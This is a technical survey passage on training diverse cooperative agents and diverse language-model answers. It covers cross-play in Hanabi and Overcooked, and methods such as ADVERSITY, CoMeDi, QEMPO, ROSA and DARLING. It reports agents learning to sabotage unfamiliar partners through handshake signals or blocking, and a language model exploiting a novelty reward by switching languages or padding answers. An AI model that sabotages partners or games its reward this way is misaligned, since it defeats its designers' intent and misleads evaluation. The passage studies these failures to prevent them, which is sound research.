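The measures of difference so far depend on what a designer chooses to compare, such as actions, joint angles or positions. Cooperative games allow another test, because two policies can play together. If each does well with a copy of itself (self-play) but the two do badly together (cross-play), they presumably play in different ways. This test needs only the game's reward. But a policy can also get a low cross-play score by detecting an unfamiliar partner and sabotaging the game.

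### Why training partners have to vary

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They use a limited supply of hints to build five colored stacks in order, for a maximum score of 25. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which independently trained agents scored 20 to 22 in self-play but only 0 to 5 with each other.

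*Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (2025) illustrates this with a small game in which two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play settles on the first or the second action. If each is equally likely, two separately trained agents average 0 together. An agent that expects either kind of partner should choose the third action and earn 1, but it can learn this only by training with both kinds.

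Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. A common approach is to train a varied pool of partners, then train a single agent to do as well as possible with all of them. This agent is called a common best response.

### Trajectory diversity

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train the pool and the best response together. Their method, TrajeDi, maximizes

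$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[v(\text{BR},\pi_i)+v(\pi_i,\pi_i)\bigr]+v(\text{BR},\text{BR})+w\cdot\text{JSD}$$

Here v(π, π′) is the return when π plays with π′, BR is the best response, and JSD is a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the trajectories of the pool's policies. As in the grid example, the ordinary divergence can't distinguish a small difference from a large one, so Lupu and colleagues add a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the trajectory each comparison covers. This ranges from one action at a time at 0 to the whole trajectory at 1, so at 0 a single odd action earns only a small part of the bonus.

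One test of TrajeDi used a game in which one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Eight row-column pairs on the diagonal pay 1, and near misses pay 0.02. The first column also pays 1 with either of the first two rows. Best responses to diverse pools of two policies always settled on the first column, and they did as well in cross-play as in self-play. Agents trained alone, and best responses to ordinary pools, did only slightly better than chance in cross-play.

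This result follows from the payoffs. One best response can earn full reward with two different policies only if both use the first column but different rows. Those two policies also work perfectly with each other, so a cross-play test would count them as the same.

In a longer paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) report that TrajeDi also improved cross-play scores in Hanabi. But *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) replaced an action-based diversity term with TrajeDi's and found almost no change in performance. In the StarCraft test described earlier, TrajeDi's four policies on the easy map all looked alike. TrajeDi limits the reward for one odd action, but this doesn't help when a trivial difference continues throughout the game, as with the cheetahs that hold their heads at slightly different angles.

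### Using incompatibility as the measure

*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) argues that agents may learn only variations of one solution if the diversity measure ignores the task's goal. Its method, LIPO, trains each policy to maximize its self-play return minus w times its cross-play return with the rest of the pool.

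The benefit is clearest in a game from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023). Two players each move left or right several times without seeing each other's moves. Many combinations of moves lead to outcome S and only one leads to outcome G. A method that rewards different actions typically found several routes to S. With a cross-play penalty at w = 1, a second policy that reaches S gains nothing, because it scores as well with the first policy as with a copy of itself, while a policy that reaches G keeps its full score. In the experiments, the second policy consistently reached G.

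LIPO's objective doesn't always penalize duplicates enough. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which agents head for the corners of a grid. A pool with one policy for each of the four corners scores 36 − 48w, because mismatched partners still earn something. A pool with two policies for corner A and two for corner B scores 40 − 40w, which is higher for every positive w. An agent trained on the second pool never meets a partner that prefers the other two corners.

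According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), the joint training can also be unstable because every policy's partners keep changing.

### Two players who both go left

Suppose two players each choose left or right. They earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Either player may also stand still, in which case they earn 0. Before choosing, each player may tap the table or nod. These signals cost nothing, and the partner sees them. Four policies are available:

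- *Left* gives no signal and goes left.
- *Right* gives no signal and goes right.
- *Tapper* taps, then goes left if its partner also tapped. Otherwise it stands still.
- *Nodder* nods, then goes left if its partner also nodded. Otherwise it stands still.

| Return when paired with | Left | Right | Tapper | Nodder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tapper | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
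| Nodder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each policy earns 1 with its own copy and 0 with any other. Left and Right are real alternatives, since a person who always goes right needs a partner like Right. Tapper and Nodder both go left, and they fail together only because each stands still when it sees the wrong signal. An agent trained with Tapper and Nodder would learn to give signals but never practice going right.

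The returns in the table can't distinguish the real alternatives from the false ones. A near-optimality constraint can't either, because all four policies earn the best possible return in self-play and therefore satisfy it even at α = 1.

Sarkar and colleagues call this kind of signal a handshake. In their example from Overcooked, a game where two players prepare and deliver meals together, one player puts a plate in an odd place. If the partner doesn't pick it up, the first player starts to sabotage the game. Handshakes barely reduce reward in self-play because a policy rarely sees the wrong response there, so it can react to one in any way.

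### Sabotage in Hanabi

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in two-player Hanabi. They trained new agents to be incompatible with each of four reference policies. Rank Bot prefers hints about card numbers, Color Bot prefers hints about colors, and Clone Bot imitates human play. The fourth, OBL, was trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions.

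Cui and colleagues used a simpler version of LIPO as their baseline. The new agent played a quarter of its training games with the reference policy, and the reward was reversed in those games. They counted a sabotage whenever an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The table compares the baseline with their method, ADVERSITY, with three training runs for each entry.

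| Reference policy | Method | Self-play | Cross-play with reference | Sabotages per game | Score between separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | Baseline | 23.86 | 0.00 | 2.36 | 0.64 |
| | ADVERSITY | 24.22 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | Baseline | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| | ADVERSITY | 24.03 | 2.98 | 0.10 | 10.93 |
| Clone Bot | Baseline | 23.90 | 0.00 | 2.17 | 6.22 |
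| | ADVERSITY | 23.94 | 7.48 | 0.05 | 21.38 |
| OBL | Baseline | 23.82 | 0.00 | 2.04 | 3.39 |
| | ADVERSITY | 24.11 | 9.07 | 0.09 | 8.33 |

A game ends with a score of 0 after three wrongly played cards, so two sabotages nearly end it. The sabotage count for Color Bot is probably too low, because color hints don't immediately show that a card is unplayable. That agent played cards blindly instead. The baseline agents averaged 1.57 sabotages per game with partners they had never trained to avoid, so they were reacting to any partner other than themselves.

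The baseline agents' self-play scores were at most 0.36 points below ADVERSITY's, so a minimum self-play score would have excluded them only if it were set almost at the best known score.

ADVERSITY makes it impossible for an agent to tell which partner it has. Because players can't see their own cards, any sequence of hints and plays is consistent with many hands. At each turn, the method randomly pairs the agent with either the reference policy or a copy of the agent. If the partner is the reference policy, the method draws a hand that would be likely if that policy had made every earlier move, lets the policy respond, and reverses the reward. Otherwise, the reward keeps its normal sign. The agent sees the same history in both cases, so playing a useless card would lower its reward when its partner is a copy, which is the more frequent case.

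ADVERSITY also has to prevent agents from developing private codes, such as a hint that means "play your oldest card" only because training happened to reinforce it. To do this, it trains a sequence of seven policies. The first interprets past moves as if a random player had made them, so only hints that carry real information are useful. Each later policy interprets past moves as if the previous policy had made them.

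The results for Rank Bot are the most convincing. The new agents consistently used color hints to indicate playable cards. One of them scored about 2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with both Color Bot and OBL, so it had learned a convention that other players could use.

The evidence is weaker for OBL. Separately trained agents averaged only 8.33 when paired with each other, and the agent in the paper's wider comparison scored at most about 4 with any of the seven other policies. That agent rarely sabotaged games, but its convention may be as arbitrary as the ones the method aims to prevent. The average cross-play score with OBL also varied widely (standard deviation 8), so some runs had probably not found a very different way of playing.

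The method needs a turn-based game in which players see each other's actions, a simulator that can continue from an imagined hand, and a model that guesses hidden cards. It also needs a lot of computing power, which Cui and colleagues call its main limitation. They ran 6,400 games in parallel to train a single policy.

### Mixed play

ADVERSITY depends on hidden information, so it can't help in games where both players see everything. For those, Sarkar and colleagues introduced mixed play in a method called CoMeDi. It trains policies one at a time and maximizes

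$$v(\pi,\pi)-w\,v(\pi,\pi^*)+w_M\,v_{\text{mixed}}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

where π* is the earlier policy that works best with the new one, and w_M is the weight on mixed play. A mixed-play episode has two parts. Up to a random moment, both players' actions come randomly from self-play or cross-play. From then on, the new policy plays with its own copy and earns normal reward.

This penalizes Tapper's behavior. In mixed play, Tapper sometimes sees that its partner has nodded, but the rest of the game is self-play, so going left would earn 1 and standing still loses that point. Tapper therefore learns to go left after either signal. Nodder learns the same, and their cross-play score rises to 1, which shows that the two policies were never meaningfully different.

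Sarkar and colleagues tested the weight w_M on a game in which two players move along a line of five positions and score by landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first policy scored a perfect 2.0 in self-play and worked much better with a hand-written partner that favored the right than with one that favored the left. The second policy should therefore work well with the left-favoring partner.

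| Weight on mixed play | Self-play | Cross-play with first policy | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with left-favoring partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed play, the second policy had the lowest cross-play score, partly because it sabotaged games by stepping off the line. With mixed play at a weight of 1, it followed the same path as the first policy in 24 percent of cross-play games, so mixed play had also removed some of the real difference between them. The weight therefore needs tuning.

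In this game, sabotage also reduced the self-play score. A floor of α = 0.9 would have excluded the policy trained without mixed play, but not the one trained with a mixed-play weight of 0.25, which still made suboptimal moves to lower its cross-play score.

### Sabotage without a signal

Mixed play and ADVERSITY both prevent a policy from recognizing its partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, point out that sabotage can also happen when there is nothing to recognize. In one of their games, the players choose at the same time and only once:

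| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two good teams are A with C and B with E. Each earns 1, and exchanging partners gives 0. If the second player on the first team switches from C to D, the team's return falls to 0.9, and the return when that player is paired with B falls from 0 to −1. The sum of the self-play returns minus w times the cross-play returns then changes from 2 to 1.9 + w, so this objective favors sabotage for any w above 0.1. The sabotaging team also just satisfies a near-optimality constraint with α = 0.9.

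D is worse than C whatever the partner does, so no sensible player would choose it. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B, but D is never a best response.

To enforce this, Lauffer and colleagues give each agent a training partner called a manipulator, which they discard after training. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its behavior will affect the agent's next learning step, and plays so that the agent, by adapting to it, becomes incompatible with the other agents.

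The requirement, as defined, doesn't exclude Tapper. Tapper earns the maximum with its own copy, so it is a best response to that copy, and its reaction to a nod never matters in those games. Another part of the training probably prevents this kind of sabotage in practice. Each agent also plays a small share of games with the other agents and tries to score well. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that training ends with rational policies.

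Lauffer and colleagues compared the methods in a small Overcooked kitchen called Cramped Room. CoMeDi's policies scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Policies trained to be incompatible without any safeguard scored 240 and 1.25. With both methods, agents in cross-play stood in front of the plates so that their partner couldn't serve anything. The manipulator method scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. They conclude that this kitchen has very little real diversity.

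Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. In the same kitchen, they again used a manipulator, this time to train a partner that exposes weaknesses in a fixed self-play policy. The fixed policy expected the players to circle each other clockwise, but the new partner moved counterclockwise. They scored 4.6 together, whereas the fixed policy scored 240 with a copy of itself. Clockwise and counterclockwise are therefore two real conventions, at least for a policy that can't adapt. The high cross-play score of 240 may mean that the agents had learned to cope with both. If so, the cross-play measure misses alternatives when policies are flexible, because an agent that prefers clockwise but follows its partner counterclockwise looks the same as one with no preference.

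The safeguard also slows training. In the experiments, training for incompatibility took about twice as long as self-play, and adding manipulators slowed it by about another factor of three. The calculation of each manipulator's influence is noisy, so it also needs large batches of games.

### Trials with people

Sarkar and colleagues also tested whether a varied pool helps an agent work with people. They trained an agent to play well with itself while imitating eight CoMeDi policies, then had 25 people play with it in Coordination Ring, an Overcooked kitchen where players easily block each other.

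| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent trained on CoMeDi policies | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| Agent trained on policies without mixed play | 2.48 |
| Agent trained on policies that differ in their actions | 2.24 |
| Self-play agent | 2.08 |

The gap between 3.68 and 2.48 is the best evidence for mixed play, because both agents learned from policies trained to be incompatible. The lead over the expert human is less certain (p = 0.045).

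Sarkar and colleagues then compared people's play with the eight policies. In 2,349 of the 5,000 situations they examined, the play clearly matched one policy, and in half of these it matched the first, which was trained by ordinary self-play. Three of the eight policies were never the best match. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first policy, yet the self-play agent on its own scored worst. Nobody followed a single policy throughout, so training with the varied pool may have helped mainly by preparing the agent for departures from the usual pattern.

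*PopGen* (2026) turns written descriptions of different behaviors into programs that act as training partners. This removes much of the incentive to sabotage because the method looks for differences in meaning instead of low scores. Agents trained with these partners did better than agents from earlier pool-based methods in all four environments tested, and their worst-case results improved. The method still had to keep the behaviors realistic while increasing diversity, and the agents have not yet been tested with people.

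## Language models: varied answers under a quality requirement

The methods so far produce variety by training several policies, or one network that takes different codes as input. A language model can produce variety from a single policy, because it may answer the same prompt differently each time. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the task ends after one action. Many prompts have a lot of acceptable answers, and the aim is to spread the model's probability over them.

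Reward training tends to make a language model's answers less varied. The reward comes from an automatic checker when answers are right or wrong, and otherwise from a reward model, a network that imitates human preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested this on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts that call for varied answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average of 5.28 answers per prompt that differed in meaning. After further training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely, the model won more quality comparisons but gave only 2.08 different answers.

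Nothing in the reward prevents this. With a single reward function, a policy that always gives the same best answer is already optimal.

### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference model, the model as it was before reward training. In RSPO, by contrast, a new policy must differ from the reference policies.

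Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, show why the penalty doesn't preserve variety. They look for the policy closest to the reference model, measured by KL divergence, among those with an average reward of at least R:

$$\min_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)\ge R$$

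Here y runs over all possible answers to one prompt. We give the reward constraint a Lagrange multiplier μ, and give a second multiplier, ν, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1-\mu\,r(y)+\nu=0$$

and therefore

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mu r(y)}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and μ is just large enough for the average reward to reach R. Maximizing reward minus a fixed weight times the divergence, as RLHF does, gives the same formula, with μ equal to 1 divided by that weight. A fixed weight can replace the constraint here, though it couldn't in DOMiNO, because KL divergence is strictly convex in the probabilities and each weight therefore has a single best policy.

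The formula multiplies the probabilities of equally good answers by the same factor, so those probabilities keep the ratios they had in the reference model. In the invented example below, answers A, B and C are equally good, D is bad, and R is 0.95.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Closest to the reference | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70% | 88.7% | 31.7% |
| B | 1 | 4% | 5.1% | 31.7% |
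| C | 1 | 1% | 1.3% | 31.7% |
| D | 0 | 25% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The policy closest to the reference gives answer A almost nine times in ten, and A is still 70 times as likely as C.

### Maximizing entropy above a minimum reward

Pan and colleagues keep the reward constraint but maximize entropy. The same derivation then gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{\mu r(y)}}{Z}$$

The ideal policy no longer depends on the reference model, and answers with equal rewards are equally likely, as in the last column of the table. This method is called QEMPO. Its ideal policy has at least as much entropy as the RLHF policy, because the RLHF policy also satisfies the constraint.

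A second version, QEMPO-KL, also limits the divergence from the reference model. Pan and colleagues set the two limits to the RLHF policy's reward and divergence. But by their first result, that policy has the smallest divergence of all policies with that much reward. No other policy satisfies both limits, so the maximization can only return the RLHF policy.

They also prove that QEMPO-KL has at least as much entropy as RLHF when the multipliers have a certain ratio. With that ratio, QEMPO-KL is the RLHF policy with every probability raised to the same power below 1 and then rescaled. This flattens the distribution but doesn't hold the reward at R. In our example, a power of one half raises the probability of the bad answer D from 5 to 15 percent.

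In practice, QEMPO doesn't enforce R either. Pan and colleagues fix 1/μ, at 0.004 in the main experiments, instead of adjusting the multiplier during training as DOMiNO does. One version of QEMPO trains on recorded pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and maximizes

$$\log\sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{\mu}\bigl[\log\pi(y^+)-\log\pi(y^-)\bigr]\right)$$

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the sigmoid function. This makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, but no term measures the average reward.

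The other version samples new answers during training. It rewards correct answers and penalizes differences between the answers' log-probabilities, which pushes the model to spread probability more evenly across answers. At first, entropy rose too far and the reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues explain that when the reward term is zero, the model can still improve its objective by raising entropy. They therefore applied the entropy term only to correct answers, which stabilized training. This resembles SMERL's switch, except that the condition is correctness instead of a score floor.

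### What the extra entropy bought

Pan and colleagues trained four small models on recorded preferences and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. They sampled 16 answers to each question, averaged scores for variety in wording, meaning and sentence structure, and had GPT-4o grade quality. Each cell below gives the variety score, then the quality score.

| Model | Before training | RLHF | QEMPO |
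|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.29 / 6.00 | 40.36 / 6.30 | 42.90 / 6.54 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 41.29 / 5.32 | 41.79 / 5.68 | 43.77 / 5.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.33 / 7.78 | 36.95 / 7.90 | 38.72 / 7.92 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 39.51 / 7.67 | 38.03 / 7.80 | 39.24 / 7.84 |

QEMPO's answers were more varied than RLHF's on every model, with no loss of quality. The quality gains on the two larger models, 0.02 and 0.04, are no bigger than the variation between runs. On the smallest Qwen model, values of 1/μ from 0.001 to 0.01 gave quality scores from 6.30 to 6.54, and the highest score came from the value used in the main experiments. The gain of 0.24 over RLHF on this model is therefore partly a result of that choice.

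QEMPO-KL was less reliable. On the 8-billion Llama model, its quality was 7.31, below both RLHF and the untrained model.

The version that samples new answers was tested on mathematics using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. QEMPO scored about the same as RLHF for a single answer, but its scores rose above RLHF's as k increased, especially on harder problems.

### Rewording without new content

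Paraphrase is the main form of degenerate diversity in language models. Entropy is measured over strings of words, and one idea can be worded in many ways. Suppose a prompt asks for a joke and has 100 good answers, of which 99 are versions of the same pun and one is a different joke. QEMPO's ideal policy gives each string a probability of 1 percent, so it tells the pun 99 percent of the time. Telling each joke half the time would give readers more variety but lower the entropy from 4.6 to 3.0 nats.

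Pan and colleagues scored variety in wording and in meaning separately. QEMPO scored 1.1 to 3.8 points higher than RLHF for wording and 0.9 to 1.8 points higher for meaning. The wording gain was larger on all four models, though the two scales may not be comparable. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RLHF lowered the meaning score from 29.55 to 27.73, and QEMPO scored 28.70, recovering about half of the loss.

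### Variety from uncertainty about the reward

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) obtains variety without a bonus for entropy or difference. It treats the reward as uncertain, for example because a prompt doesn't reveal what the user wants. If the user might prefer any of several answers, it makes sense to offer different ones.

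Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution ρ over reward functions. It samples n answers, draws a reward function R, and pays the highest reward that any of the answers earns under R:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n\sim\pi}\Bigl[\max_i R(y_i)\Bigr]$$

In their example, actions A and B are worth 1 and action C is worth 0. Ordinary training is indifferent between always choosing A and mixing A with B. ROSA splits the reward into two functions, one that pays only for A and one that pays only for B, and draws each half the time. If the policy chooses A with probability a and B with probability b, its score is

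$$\tfrac12\bigl[1-(1-a)^n\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[1-(1-b)^n\bigr]$$

Each bracket is the chance that at least one of the n answers earns the reward. Once the group contains an A, another adds nothing, so for any n of at least 2 the unique best policy chooses A and B with probability 1/2 each. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the same result for any number of equally likely reward functions that each reward a different answer.

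Both factors are necessary. With n = 1, the score is just the average reward. With a single reward function, always giving the highest-reward answer is optimal for any n.

Unequal probabilities for the reward functions produce unequal mixtures. If the function for A has probability 0.7, the best policy chooses A 70 percent of the time with n = 2 and 57 percent with n = 4. A larger n evens out the mixture but can slow training, because an answer earns credit only if it beats every other answer in the group, and tied answers earn none.

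### Does ROSA rank imperfect policies correctly?

GX-Chen and colleagues object to diversity bonuses because a bonus can give a worse policy a higher score than a better one. We can check this with the same three actions by comparing ROSA at n = 4 with a reward multiplied by the share of other answers that differ.

| Policy | Average reward | Reward × difference | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
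| Half A, half B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Quarter A, quarter B, half C | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

The multiplied reward ranks "half A, half C" above "always A", although C is worthless. ROSA avoids that mistake, but it ranks the last policy, which is wrong half the time, above one that is always right. If one kind of user wants A and another wants B, this ranking is defensible, because "always A" never satisfies the second kind. If A and B are two correct answers, the ranking has the same fault that the paper criticizes in bonuses.

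Their claim holds in a narrower sense. Under ROSA, moving probability from C to A or B always raises the score. With the multiplied reward, moving probability from C to A lowers the score once A has more than half of the probability.

They make a related objection to rewards for a whole group of answers, such as average reward times the share of distinct answers. If a group has four answers, each drawn at random from A and B with equal probability, its average score is 0.47. Replacing one of them with the worthless C raises the average to 0.52. *Poly-EPO* (2026), which uses an objective of this kind, defends giving credit to exploratory answers that turn out to be wrong on the grounds that exploration may help the model learn.

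### Experiments with several reward functions

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a tiny network with two reward functions that were exact opposites, so their average was always zero. The network learned nothing with ordinary training, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of answer.

A more realistic test used Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each of four reward functions gave reward only for correct answers in a different length range, with the shortest range under 400 characters and the longest over 4,000. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters. ROSA's answers covered all four ranges, with the same overall accuracy.

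This kind of variety can be mere padding. For one short calculation with complex numbers, the trained model gave a correct answer in 196 characters and another in 4,245. The longer one repeats the calculation several times and adds general remarks about the uses of complex numbers. It is rewarded for its length, and GX-Chen and colleagues measured only correctness and length. ROSA gives no extra reward for rewording within one reward function, but the designer has to divide the acceptable answers among the functions, and a poor division produces answers that differ only superficially.

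They also trained the model with eight judges per problem, of which only six, three or one had the correct answer, and didn't tell it which ones did. ROSA held up better than ordinary training and than two methods that discount answers on which the judges disagree. It also did better on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, when it could make several attempts. This is the best evidence for the argument from uncertainty, because several different answers are useful when nobody knows which judges are right.

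### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, deals with paraphrase directly. It uses a classifier trained on human judgments to decide whether two answers say essentially the same thing. An answer's difference score is the share of the other answers in its group that the classifier labels as different. If two of four jokes rely on the same pun, each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. DARLING multiplies this share, scaled to between 0 and 1, by the quality reward.

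This is the multiplied reward from the table above, but its ranking problem matters less in training than in theory. DARLING computes the product separately for each answer, so an answer with a quality reward of 0 still earns 0, however different it is.

The experiments trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight answers per prompt. The win rate below is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o and corrected for length.

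| Model and training | Win rate | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaling | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Reward for unusual wording | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING gained both quality and variety, but part of the gain comes from omitting a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within the group. This omission alone accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points by which the smaller model improved on GRPO. It also affects variety, as the same classifier reward gave only 3.35 different answers when the step was included. On a separate set of hard mathematics and coding prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1 percent against GRPO's 33.9, a difference within the margin of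 error.

For competition mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognize different solution strategies. With one attempt per problem, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING solved 26.9 percent of problems, compared with 23.4 percent for GRPO. With 128 attempts, the figures were 61.0 and 53.4 percent. Three of the four test sets have only 30 problems each.

The table's reward for unusual wording counts four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. Training with it did nearly as well as DARLING on quality but much worse on variety in meaning. In mathematics, the model learned to exploit the reward by switching languages or by adding, after the final answer, reflections on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy with one attempt fell to 22.5 percent, below GRPO's.

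The classifier reduces the reward for paraphrasing but can't rule it out. On held-out answers, it agreed with human annotators 78 percent of the time. The mathematics classifier agreed with its reference labels 89 percent of the time, but another language model produced those labels. NoveltyBench scores answers with a different classifier trained on the same human judgments, so the two classifiers may make the same mistakes.

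The sample answers are also less impressive than the counts. One prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, with no explanation. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice), and each answer included a paragraph of reasons despite the instruction. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a shopper would probably call them the same suggestion.

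### Numbered roles and a quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reuses SMERL's idea of one network with several codes. Its method, MoDA, adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" to the prompt and trains six roles to answer the same question differently. Like DOMiNO, MoDA measures difference by the distance to the nearest neighbor, using embeddings of the six answers.

Only answers above a quality threshold earn this bonus. MoDA sets the threshold separately for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model:

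$$\text{threshold}=\text{lowest score}+f\cdot(\text{highest score}-\text{average score})$$

where f is a setting. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and f is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5, well below the original model's average of 5. The gate can therefore admit answers that are worse than usual, and the separate quality reward has to push them higher. MoDA also penalizes excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role number, all of which could raise the measured difference without adding content.

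When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model, Qwen3-8B, gave about 18 different shades and MoDA gave 40. On prompts chosen to test variety, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between answers by 155.5 percent. It also raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 10.3 percentage points over the original model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. MoDA had a higher embedding distance than DivPO (0.482 against 0.274) and was 7 points more accurate. DivPO trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is both good and unusual.

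The embedding distance is close to what MoDA trains on, so a large gain on it is unsurprising. Counting shades is a better check, because it is easier to spot two names for the same color than two versions of the same essay.

Large differences between answers may also not last. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies groups of language models that interact over many turns and converge on similar content. Training the models to differ in meaning from their recent messages, the start of the conversation and each other substantially raised the measured diversity, but it did not provide a clear way to keep them exploring a broad range of ideas over a long interaction.

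## How much reward to give up

DOMiNO requires every policy to reach at least 90 percent of the best return, while under MoDA's gate an answer can receive a diversity bonus even if it is worse than the original model's average. The other methods differ just as much in how they limit the loss of reward, and several don't limit it at all.

| Method | What has to meet a limit | What training maximizes | Estimate of the best return | Tolerance |
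|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL | Return of an episode, before its steps earn a bonus | Task reward plus bonus | One SAC agent trained beforehand | 5% for the moving point, 10% for simulated bodies |
| DOMiNO | Average return of each policy | Difference in expected features | Current return of the first policy | α = 0.9 in the main tests |
| RSPO | Difference from each reference policy | Task reward | Not needed | No limit on lost reward |
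| SIPO | Distance from each reference policy | Task reward | Not needed | No limit on lost reward |
| DvD | Nothing | Total return plus w times the determinant | Not needed | No limit; w is 0 or 0.5 |
| LIPO, CoMeDi | Nothing | Self-play return minus w times cross-play return (CoMeDi adds mixed play) | Not needed | No limit on lost reward |
| QEMPO | Average reward, in theory | Entropy | Not needed | A minimum R in theory, a fixed multiplier in practice |
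| MoDA | Quality of an answer, before it earns a bonus | Quality plus bonus | Five answers from the original model | Depends on the setting f |

Only SMERL and DOMiNO compare a policy with an estimate of the best return. With RSPO and SIPO, the loss depends on how much the required difference between policies reduces return, so a designer learns its size only after training. SIPO lost 29 to 34 percent on the simulated human body. A floor on return lets the designer choose the acceptable loss before training, but a designer who sets the floor as a percentage has to know what it is a percentage of.

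### Adding a constant to the reward

Suppose every episode in the earlier example of four ways to walk to a goal lasts 50 steps, and we add 2 points to the reward for each step. The returns of A, A′, B and C rise from 100, 99, 92 and 85 to 200, 199, 192 and 185. The task and the ranking stay the same because every policy gains 100 points. But α = 0.9 now sets the floor at 180, which admits C, and the most distant pair becomes C and either A or A′. With ε = 10, the floor is 190, which still excludes C.

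Adding c to every return raises the loss that α permits from (1 − α)v* to (1 − α)(v* + c). This holds only for episodes of fixed length, because otherwise the constant also rewards longer episodes.

Real reward functions often contain such a constant. The simulated human that Parker-Holder and colleagues used to test DvD earns about 5,000 points for standing still through a whole episode, and DvD's best policies had a median return of 6,091. With α = 0.8 the floor would be 4,873, so a policy that only stands still would count as near-optimal. With α = 0.9 the floor would be 5,482, so a policy would need only about 44 percent of the points that DvD's best policies earned beyond those for standing still.

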